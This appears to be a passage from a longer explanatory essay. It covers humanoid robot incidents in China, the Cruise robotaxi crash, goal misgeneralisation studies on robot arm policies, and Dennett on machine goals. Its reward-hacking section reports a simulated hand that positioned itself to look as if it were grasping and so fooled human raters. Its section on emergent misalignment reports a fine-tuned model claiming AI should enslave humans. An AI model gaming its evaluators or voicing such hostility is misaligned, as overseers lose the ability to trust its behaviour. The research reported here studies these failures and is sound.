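In April 2026, a humanoid robot dancing at a sports event at Xi'an Eurasia University turned towards a student, approached her and hugged her until staff separated them. She was unhurt. Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026) reports that some people online wondered whether the robot had developed "independent awareness", while others suspected that an operator was responsible or that the hug was a planned stunt.

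After a humanoid robot grabbed a student at a dance event in China, a university employee called it a malfunction of an AI program. The company that had supplied the robot said instead that several drones flying during the performance might have disrupted the robot's signals, according to *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026). Daily Excelsior's *Humanoid Robot creates flutter hugging student at a dance event in China* attributes the company's explanation to the Chinese outlet Shangyou News.

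Interference usually destroys or delays messages. Digital radio links generally include a check value with each message so the receiver can discard damaged ones. A dancing robot that missed a command to turn or stop might keep going, fall behind the music and end up facing the wrong person. This could explain why the robot approached the student, but it doesn't explain as well why its arms closed around her, because lost messages don't normally produce a hug. The arm movement might have been an ordinary dance gesture performed in the wrong place, or an operator might have commanded it. The university said the hug wasn't part of the routine and the company denied arranging it, but neither rules out a gesture that became a hug only because somebody was standing there.

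Engineers could have tested the company's explanation by checking the robot's receiver for a log of missing messages and by running the dance again with and without drones overhead. The reports mention no such test. The university had returned the robot to the company after the event, so the company had the best access to the evidence and also the most to lose if the design was at fault.

Gao Huan, a laboratory deputy director at Chongqing Normal University, told reporters that the hug wasn't evidence of awareness. According to Ticong, he thought the more likely cause was an anomaly in motion control, a deviation in execution or too little safety redundancy at the venue. He was judging from what usually goes wrong and did not claim to have examined this robot. He also asked why the robot could still reach a person after it had started behaving abnormally. Even if interference caused the first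 wrong step, the organisers would still have to explain why nothing stopped the robot before it reached her.

### A routine with a child in range

A robot can also hurt somebody by correctly performing a movement in the wrong place. In a video that spread in June 2026, a G1 in a clown wig performs a spinning kick at a public demonstration in Xinjiang and hits a child in the stomach. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, says the child was not seriously injured. The widely shared Reddit post was titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child".

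In a prepared routine, the robot's controller typically follows a stored sequence of poses. Unless someone has added a system that detects people and interrupts the sequence, the robot will perform a kick whether or not the floor is clear. It could hit a child even if every joint reached its target on time. In that case the fault lies with whoever decided how close the audience could stand.

The safe distance also has to allow for drift. A leg 0.6 metres long sweeps a circle of about that radius when the robot spins on the spot. If the robot can drift a metre from its mark during the routine, the kick can reach 1.6 metres from the mark and may hit spectators who were out of reach at the start.

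It is unclear whether this happened in Xinjiang. Prada's article says under its headline that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", but it names no engineer and gives no evidence. The organisers could check by running the routine again on an empty floor. If the kick was part of the routine, it should occur at the same point. If it doesn't, somebody would have to look for an operator's command or a fault. Even a planned kick would not excuse the demonstration, because the robot would still have needed at least as much space as if the kick were a mistake.

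### Two accounts of one kick

In September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand. This looks more purposeful than the other incidents because the engineer was using the remote to control the robot. Whatever caused the kick, he briefly lost control of the robot, because he had to pick up the remote before he could direct it again.

Press accounts differ on whether the robot's developers explained the kick. Khaama Press reports that neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says the developers attributed the kick to a feedback failure in the control system or to a miscalibrated motion sensor. Both could be right if the developers spoke after Khaama Press wrote its article, but RT en Español doesn't name the developers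 or say where they made the statement.

Other details differ too. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the robot, while the Greek outlet iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026) says it was a Unitree. Both could be right if a laboratory was running its own software on a Unitree body, but neither article says so. Khaama Press reports that the engineer dodged the first kick and the second knocked the remote away, while RT en Español gives the reverse order. RT en Español also dates the event to 7 September, but that is the date of the social media post it reproduces and may only be when the video appeared.

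Even if the developers did make the statement, "feedback or calibration" only names two possible causes. The two faults would usually leave different traces. A miscalibrated sensor would probably give a wrong reading even while the robot stood still. If the feedback loop was unstable, the records should show corrections growing from one cycle to the next. A team that had examined either kind of evidence should have been able to give a more specific explanation.

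Khaama Press also mentions that the robot ended the demonstration with a gesture like a martial arts bow. The kicks may therefore have been part of a martial arts routine, with the engineer standing within reach, as the child may have been in Xinjiang. This is only a guess, but it fits the published details about as well as a bad sensor does. A recording of the commands sent to the robot would help to decide between the two explanations.

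### An explanation that people could check

Better reporting doesn't necessarily explain the cause any better. In August 2025 Reuters described two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In the first, previously unreported, a boat stalled off California, and while officials were working on a software problem, another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, which Defense Scoop had already reported, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters verified videos of the collision and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat hitting a wave just before it rides up over the other one.

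The collision is well documented, but the explanation of its cause comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge. That person told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon also paused a contract with one of the software suppliers, according to two other people. The pause suggests that somebody there had doubts about the software, but it isn't evidence of a particular fault.

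In the most thoroughly documented case, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. If a person had been driving the taxi, witnesses might well have thought the driver was fleeing.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from their published reports. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour (30 kilometres an hour). Its bodywork partly blocked its laser sensors' view of her, and its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

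The car moved because its software followed a rule about what to do after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still, depending on details such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this one as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body made a wheel slip, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving properly and gradually brought it to a stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software never recognised that somebody was underneath. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

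The figures are consistent. Koopman reports that the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact, when the taxi was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 21 feet in 0.78 seconds. The taxi dragged her 20 feet in roughly seven seconds, an average of about 2 miles an hour. This is well below the peak, as expected for a car that slipped and then slowed to a stop.

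Cruise also tested its explanation. It spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and simulating similar collisions, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then changed the collision software and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story, because Cruise identified a particular part of the software and what should happen when somebody changes it.

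The investigation wasn't fully independent, since Cruise paid Exponent and ran the simulations itself. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's own description of the defect in its recall summary. Cruise also did not volunteer to regulators that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But the reports contained enough detail for an outsider to challenge them. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent said the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman uses Exponent's timeline to point out that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

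Exponent found no hardware or software failure, because the program ran as its engineers had written it. Cruise still recalled all 950 units of the software as defective, because the design was inadequate for a person lying low in front of the car. Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency. It is still an ordinary fault in the sense used here, because the cause was in the engineered system, even though a search for broken parts would have missed it.

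### Why a kick looks deliberate

People see intentions in movement even when the moving things have no limbs or faces. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, then asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, often in stories about fighting and chasing.

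Heider and Simmel's study shows how readily people describe motion in terms of purposes, particularly when one thing approaches another and the other moves away, as in a video of an engineer backing away from a robot. It doesn't show that people will believe any machine has a mind, because the students presumably knew that triangles don't want anything, and Heider and Simmel had made the film with suggestive movements.

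A human shape makes such a description even easier. People usually see legs kick for a reason, so a robot's swinging leg suggests a motive in a way that a jammed conveyor belt doesn't. Faces and costumes have a similar effect. Prada joked that the robot in the clown wig felt embarrassment and shame as it backed away from the child, then added that it felt neither and that viewers were seeing its handlers' embarrassment. The robot in the motion-capture video dropped to its knees because it was copying a man in pain, though the movement could pass for mockery or remorse.

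The choice of videos makes faults look even more intentional. heise notes that malfunctions during robot development usually don't reach the public. Suppose faulty robots make a thousand stray kicks, most of which hit nothing, and one happens to hit a remote control. Millions of people will watch that kick and find its aim suspiciously good because they haven't seen the other 999.

### When "malfunction" is also a guess

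Someone who suspects that a robot acted on purpose could fairly object that its makers and the press also offer little evidence when they blame a malfunction. In the cases above, heise gives no source for the code error it reports, the explanation for the Xi'an hug came from a company with a reason to prefer it, and the account of the Shaoxing kick came from unnamed developers. Dynamic Business says that experts consistently attribute such events to technical glitches, but doesn't name any of these experts.

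Summaries can also present a tentative explanation as fact. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are written by software and labelled as such. The company in the Xi'an case had mentioned possible interference, but OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* says interference caused the malfunction. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* attributes the May 2025 thrashing to an "auto-correction system", without saying who established this. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* gives several causes for the motion-capture kick, including a faulty distance measurement and a technical delay, and repeatedly calls the kick a malfunction, although the robot was copying its operator. These entries summarise news reports, some of which had repeated a guess, so they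 can't be counted as findings.

The word "malfunction" is also too vague to settle the dispute. It usually means that a machine did something its owners didn't want, which would be just as true if the machine had learned to pursue the wrong objective. To rule that out, investigators have to identify a cause, such as a late signal or a misclassified collision, and show that the evidence favours it over the alternatives.

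An ordinary fault is still the reasonable first suspect. Balance controllers can become unstable, radio links sometimes drop messages and operators sometimes misjudge distances. A robot that copies a man in a suit or plays back a dance can kick somebody without having a goal of its own, and nothing in the reports on these robots points to a component that could have formed a plan to hurt an engineer. But this is a judgement about what usually happens. If somebody thinks 99 in 100 stray kicks come from ordinary faults, and then watches a video that would look much the same whether a fault or a goal caused the kick, the estimate should stay at 99 in 100. The video doesn't confirm that there was a fault or show which fault it was.

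The published evidence does not establish what caused the May 2025 thrashing, the Xi'an hug or the Shaoxing kick, but it suggests that an ordinary fault is likely in each case. That explanation is more certain for the motion-capture kick, because the copying is visible throughout the video. It is most certain for the Cruise case, because investigators traced the error through the car's data and Cruise reported that changing the software would have changed the outcome. The component that failed in the Cruise case was still doing a narrow job that engineers had specified. A robot that has learned in training to respond to the wrong cue can have sound hardware, a clear radio signal and no bug in its code, so a search for the faults described here would find nothing.

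## Skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong thing

If the box robot has the charger habit described earlier, it learned to walk to the loading door the same way it learned to carry boxes well, by copying its demonstrators. A learned error like this produces smooth, well-directed movement, so onlookers can easily think it is intentional.

### Two ways to fail somewhere new

Suppose the company moves the conveyor three metres to the left. One robot sets off for the new position, stumbles on the unfamiliar route and drops its box. Another walks steadily to where the conveyor used to be and lowers its box onto the bare floor. The first robot has a capability failure, meaning that it could not carry out the behaviour. The second may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a robot keeps its skills under distribution shift but uses them for an objective other than the intended one.

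The best-known early case comes from CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end, often without collecting the coin. It could still play well, but it had learned to aim for something that coincided with getting the coin only in training, such as reaching the end of the level.

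Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a way to distinguish a loss of skill from skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, a substitute that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. They tested the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and scored it both for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. A mouse that can't navigate the mazes scores badly on both. If it misses the cheese but reliably reaches the corner, it can still navigate but is pursuing the wrong goal. Standard training produced this second result when the cheese had rarely been outside the corner.

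The check only works if somebody names the substitute objective in advance, because any smooth movement perfectly achieves some objective, even if it is only to end up where the robot stopped. The box robot's walk would fit the goal of reaching the door, the charger or the daylight outside equally well, and observers can't tell from a single walk which it was. If somebody moved the charger to the opposite wall and the robot still went to the door, that would at least rule out the charger as the target.

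### How an average hides the exceptions

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average score over the training situations. If rare situations are the only ones that penalise the wrong objective, they barely affect that average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for scores between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner costs the mouse the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most one point in each of those mazes and nothing elsewhere, so

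average loss ≤ α

If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in a thousand, ignoring it lowers the average score by at most 0.001 points. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best possible average, it could produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. The proof shows only that this can happen, so the paper also reports experiments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of mazes with cheese outside the corner, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training produced corner-seeking mice until α reached about 10 per cent. In a similar game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1 per cent of mazes was enough to make the mouse look for the cheese instead of the dish. They report that 2 per cent had been enough in Langosco's CoinRun experiment. The necessary share depends on the task, so a few unusual demonstrations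 may not be enough for a robot.

Their remedy is to train on the situations in which the policy does worst compared with what was possible. They measure this by the policy's regret:

regret = best possible score in this maze − the policy's score in this maze

A second program looks for mazes with high regret and presents them more often. Going to the corner produces high regret when the cheese is not there, so those mazes become common in training. When they made up 1 per cent of the mazes at the start, every version of this method taught the mouse to go for the cheese. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked at every tested share above zero. In a harder game with keys and chests, however, one version that had to estimate the best possible score from past attempts did worse than standard training.

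The method works only if developers can create situations that reveal the problem and the reward is correct in those situations. A warehouse robot's makers could test it in simulation with the conveyor in different places, but only if someone realizes the conveyor might move or the second program is free to move it.

### Arms that do the wrong task well

The clearest robot evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose tests of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 are described above. Success rates alone can't distinguish a capability failure from goal misgeneralisation, so they also recorded what the arm did when it failed. They ran 381 simulated probes of π0.5, changing the request or the scene in ways that mostly called for a different movement. In one, the new instruction named a plate, but the arm picked up a bowl and placed it neatly on a cabinet, as the policy had learned to do.

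A person watched each run and compared it with the original task, the changed request and the other tasks in the training data. The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69 per cent of the runs, carried out the changed request or came close in 27 per cent, and moved with no recognisable plan in 4 per cent. If clumsiness had caused most of the failures, many more runs should have shown no recognisable plan. A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs, and the two agreed about nine times in ten on whether the arm was following a familiar behaviour.

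These figures don't measure how often π0.5 does the wrong task in normal use, because Chen and colleagues designed the probes to expose the problem. In two kinds of probe, the familiar behaviour could still be correct. Without those, its share rises to 87 per cent of 291 runs. GR00T-N1.7 gave a similar result on the same 381 probes, with familiar behaviour in 73 per cent of runs, but it collapsed more often, in 13 per cent.

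The instructions had some effect on the policy. In 59 of the 381 runs, the arm did a third task it had learned instead of the original or the requested one. If the words had no effect, it should have stayed with the original task. The arm did a third task most often when several parts of the request changed at once in a scene that ten tasks shared (21 of 30 runs).

The robot was also using its cameras. In nine probes, Chen and colleagues swapped the named object with another one, then moved that other object 10 centimetres from the named object's usual place. All nine times, the arm went to the wrong object and adjusted its reach for the shift, whereas a robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it.

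Chen and colleagues also found a software fault in the test. For two kinds of test, the published LIBERO-PRO program gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the changed one, so a policy that followed its instruction would have appeared to ignore the change. They corrected this before collecting their results. To confirm that one set of changed tasks was possible, they wrote a simple program that was given every object's position. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 11 per cent.

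Chen and colleagues then tested whether something inside the policy selects the task. In π0.5, one part of the network turns the images and the instruction into a large set of numbers, and another part uses these numbers to produce movements. For 50 pairs of tasks, with four runs each, they replaced the numbers throughout the run with ones computed from the other task's opening image and instruction. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement. A similar intervention on GR00T-N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 runs.

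The internal state therefore influences where the arm goes, but the arm did not complete the other task in any of the redirected runs on either model. One likely reason is that the replacement numbers came from a still picture, so the policy no longer had an up-to-date view of the scene. Saying that the researchers had found the robot's goal and swapped it for another would overstate the result.

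### Following the scene or following the words

A shortcut is a cue that predicted the right action in training but no longer does in use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguish two kinds in VLAs. With a scene shortcut, the arm does whatever task it usually did in that scene, regardless of the request. With an instruction shortcut, it goes to where the named object used to be, even if the object has moved.

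They separated the two in simulation by leaving a scene unchanged and asking for a different object in it. That object was in view, but not where it had been in the demonstrations for it. This table shows where each VLA's gripper first closed.

| Model | Runs | Place of the scene's usual task | Usual place of the requested object | The requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
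| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The gripper closed somewhere else in the few remaining runs. In nearly every run, the arm moved steadily to a plausible but wrong place. Someone watching a single run could not tell which shortcut was responsible.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction the same but moved the object, π0.5 did slightly better than the others and sometimes reached it. The researchers also examined the network's attention, which determines how strongly one part of the input draws on information from another. Attention from the words naming a moved object to the part of the image showing it was about six times as strong as to an average part. So the policy had some information about where the object was, but the arm still usually went to the old place.

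The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. It can first combine with the image, so that the part producing the movements reads an image already marked with what the words refer to. Or that part can read the words directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately over 200 runs with moved objects, counting only reaches that a shortcut could not explain:

- With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object 29 times.
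- With the route through the image blocked, it never did.
- With the direct route blocked, it did so 64 times, and the gripper closed at the old place 61 times instead of 119.
- With both blocked, it did so 4 times.

The route through the image was already guiding the arm towards the object, while the direct route was pulling it back to the old place. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so the conflict doesn't show. In those scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route blocked. A developer who tested only familiar scenes would have seen no sign that the direct route could cause trouble.

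Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route's influence and cancelled the direct route's while the policy was running. On a standard set of tests with moved objects, task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. They did not retrain the policy, so it must already have had the ability it had failed to use. This is better evidence against a capability failure than Chen and colleagues' improvement on a physical arm, because their retraining may have given the policy an ability it lacked.

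The correction raised success in reaching the moved milk carton from 0 to 46 of 50 attempts, but did not improve it for barbecue sauce. The network's attention had shown little preference for the sauce over other objects, so the policy may have been unable to identify the sauce, which would be a capability failure. The same policy can therefore make the same visible mistake for two different reasons. Zhang and colleagues worked only in simulation, and the result doesn't carry over to every model. In π0, blocking the direct route produced no reaches to a moved object.

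### Why more of the same demonstrations do not help

To see how training leaves room for shortcuts, imagine two cans on a table. In every demonstration of "pick up the cola", the cola is on the left, and in every demonstration of "pick up the coffee", the coffee is on the right. A policy could learn either of these rules:

1. Find the named can in the image and reach for it.
2. Reach left for "cola" and right for "coffee".

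Both rules produce the demonstrated movement in every recording, so imitation learning scores them equally. A thousand more recordings with the cans in the same places would not change this, because the rules produce different movements only when somebody moves the cans.

Conditional entropy puts a number on the problem. It measures how uncertain one thing remains once another is known. For the movement m and the instruction ℓ,

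H(m | ℓ) = − Σ p(m, ℓ) log₂ p(m | ℓ)

where the sum runs over all combinations of movement and instruction in the recordings. In the example, the instruction always determines the direction. Every p(m | ℓ) that occurs is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so the entropy is 0 bits. The image can't reduce an uncertainty that is already zero, so the recordings give the policy no reason to look for the can.

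If the cola is on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and the policy can get that information only from the image. If the cola is on the right in just one recording in a hundred, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A policy that never looks for the can would then still match 99 per cent of the recordings, much like the mouse that ignores cheese.

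Chen and colleagues apply the same measure to the task T in their simulated training data. They write H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 because the instruction ℓ nearly always identifies the task. Where each scene s belongs to one task, the scene identifies it too, so they also write H(T | s) ≈ 0. Either cue is then enough to identify the task, which would allow both shortcuts that Zhang and colleagues found.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, apply the argument to robots that ignore their instructions. The information that an instruction ℓ and an action a share, once the policy has seen the image v, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that the image leaves:

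I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If the instruction is always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view, the right-hand side is close to zero and the words add almost nothing. Lian and colleagues checked this by training a VLA without instructions. On three sets of simulated tasks in which each scene had one task, it succeeded in 86 to 99.6 per cent of attempts, close to the normal model's rate. On a fourth set, where several tasks shared a scene, it succeeded in only 9.8 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent for the normal model. That set has ten tasks, so 9.8 per cent is about what a robot would score by picking one at random. A high success rate on the other three sets is therefore almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

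Chen and colleagues' experiments with training data support this explanation. In simulation, they increased the number of demonstrations from a quarter of the original set to all of it, but success on tests that needed a different movement stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in familiar scenes. The physical arm showed the same pattern when putting four objects in a box. With 100 demonstrations of each object in a single layout, it succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts with objects in new positions. With a quarter as many demonstrations, it succeeded once.

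After retraining, the arm succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, up from 3. Most of the improvement came from using four layouts instead of one, which alone raised the number of successes to 30. It rose to 35 when training also processed recordings in pairs that had the same instruction but different layouts. With only 40 attempts for each policy, the difference between 30 and 35 could be chance, but either gain over the original 3 is very unlikely to be.

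Variety helps only if the policy can detect what it needs to respond to. In one simulated experiment, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success in familiar scenes dropped from 94 to 24 per cent. The same instruction could now require different movements, and the image didn't show clearly enough which one was correct.

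Varied training data also removes only the shortcuts it contradicts. In one set of tasks, every instruction named the same black bowl. After the new training, when a request named a new destination, π0.5 wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29. But when the request named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because nothing in the training data had required it to pay attention to the object's name. Similarly, demonstrations with the conveyor in several places might teach the box robot to find the conveyor without teaching it to check which box to carry.

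Shortcuts can involve the robot's own movements as well as scenes and words. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up and place objects with a physical robot. In one test of 50 attempts, an object held near the wrist camera diverted the arm from its target 68 per cent of the time. In another test of 50, the arm lifted after closing its gripper on nothing 82 per cent of the time. In successful demonstrations, a lift always follows a grasp, so a policy can learn to lift whenever the gripper closes. A box robot with this shortcut might miss its box and still walk carefully to the conveyor without it.

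Liu and colleagues changed the training data by adding distracting objects to the wrist images, writing more detailed instructions and including recordings of random and failed movements. The two failure rates fell to 20 and 24 per cent. They point out that relabelling failed attempts can't teach the policy a recovery that nobody recorded, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp.

The underlying vision-language model, as well as the training data, can affect whether a VLA learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each shown from a different camera angle, then paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle. Some models followed the camera angle and did the wrong task, while SmolVLA did not. When they rebuilt SmolVLA around a different vision-language model,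 the shortcut appeared. Better scores on general vision-language benchmarks did not predict resistance to the shortcut.

SmolVLA did take a shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' tests, going to the scene's usual place in 167 of 200 runs. The two experiments used different training data and different cues, so a model that resists one shortcut may still take another. A manufacturer therefore can't show that a robot is free of shortcuts by naming the model it runs on.

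### A wrong goal or a habit

These results allow two readings. In the first, the arm has learned the wrong goal, such as "get whatever is in this spot". It pursues that goal skilfully, adjusting when the object shifts and ignoring a correct instruction that conflicts with it. The arm also passes Abdel Sadek and colleagues' check fairly well, since it often completes a familiar task while failing the requested one. The comparison uses tasks already in the training data, so nobody has to invent a goal afterwards to fit the movement.

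The other reading is that the arm has learned a set of habits. The scene or the instruction triggers a familiar movement, which the arm corrects as it moves, using its camera images. Chen and colleagues describe the behaviour as resembling retrieval but don't claim to have identified a mechanism. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish shortcut reward functions, where the system behaves as though it had a different objective, from shortcut policies, where a cue triggers an action. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" mainly for shortcut reward functions.

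For the arms, the evidence fits habits better than goals. They mostly adjust only to small changes in an object's position. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 24 per cent of those moved by more than 30. Two related models, π0 and π0-FAST, reached some objects moved a short distance and almost none moved by more than 30 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vision may refine a movement towards a familiar place without redirecting it. In a few of Chen and colleagues' runs, the arm combined parts of two demonstrated tasks into a sequence that fulfilled neither the original request nor the new one, which is easier to explain as two habits than as one goal.

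The mouse is a stronger case for a wrong goal than the arms, which never had to find a new way to their wrong destinations. Every maze has a different layout, so the mouse can't repeat a fixed series of turns. It has to find a new route each time, and it still ends up in the same wrong corner. Whether even the mouse has a goal depends on the criteria in the next section.

The two readings lead to different predictions about the box robot. If staff closed the loading door and left the charger outside, a robot acting from habit would probably walk up to the door and stop or bump into it. If the robot went round through the office to reach the charger, a habit learned from demonstrations of the usual route would be a poor explanation. Safety staff would have reason to worry in either case, but a barrier that contains a robot acting from habit might not contain one that looks for another way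 to the charger.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward or the demonstrations are correct, because the training situations were too similar to one another. Reward hacking happens when the reward is flawed and the policy finds a way to score highly that its designers didn't intend. The policy's behaviour is then already wrong during training, so developers have a better chance of noticing the problem before the robot starts work, provided that they watch what the policy does as well as its score.

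The standard robot example comes from OpenAI's 2017 *Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a simulated robot hand that learned to grasp an object from human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and training rewarded movements like those they had chosen. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Some movements happened to look like a grasp from that angle, people preferred them, and training made them more likely. This is enough to explain the behaviour without calling it deception. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding visual markers that made depth easier to judge.

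A more recent example from robotics is the humanoid policy mentioned earlier, which avoided a jump because staying down earned more of the smaller rewards. In both cases, the reward favoured something other than the task. Neither involved a working robot that was trying to raise its score. A robot whose policy is fixed after training receives no rewards at work, so it would keep repeating any trick it had learned. To find the cause, engineers would need the reward formula and the training videos as well as the records of the incident.

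### Narrow training with broad effects

In the cases so far, narrow training leaves a robot with narrow errors. A more worrying possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's conduct in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied code with security flaws and didn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

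A comparison model was fine-tuned on the same kind of insecure code, but the users in its training examples requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This model did not develop the broader problem. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered as well as its content, so the result is hard to explain as a general loss of quality from fine-tuning.

The result is relevant to robots because VLAs contain a vision-language model, and developers often fine-tune them on narrow tasks. But Betley and colleagues tested text and code, and none of the robot experiments described here looked for the same effect in movement. The robot arms repeated tasks that somebody had shown them, in circumstances where those tasks were wrong. Emergent misalignment in a robot would involve harmful behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. For example, researchers might train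 a robot to leave boxes where people could trip over them, and then find that it also handed tools to people blade first. They would also need a comparison robot with the same amount of harmless training, because a robot that had only become clumsier might make the same mistake.

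## When it is right to say that a robot has a goal

The driver at the loading door thought that the box robot wanted to get out. To check that, we need an account of what it takes for a machine to have a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts, and none of those described here requires the machine to feel anything. They differ mainly on whether behaviour is enough or whether the machine must also represent the goal internally.

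### Goals as a way of predicting

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, so people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants. Dennett argues that if the intentional stance reliably gives many correct predictions about a thing, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

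This seems to count too many things as having goals. Dennett imagines somebody claiming that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everybody already knew it would, and the person making the claim chose the belief and the desire to fit. The driver's claim has the same weakness if he makes it only after seeing where the robot went.

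Another worry is that goals would depend on who is watching, since an engineer who fully understands a machine doesn't need to talk about its goals. Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) called something an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of somebody trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he was discouraging the idea that this makes goals a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move as he orders 500 shares. But unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss a real pattern. Similarly, even if engineers could calculate every step of the box robot from its network and camera images, it could still be true that the robot reaches the charger from wherever it starts. That pattern would also help predict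 what the robot does in cases nobody has calculated, such as when the door is shut.

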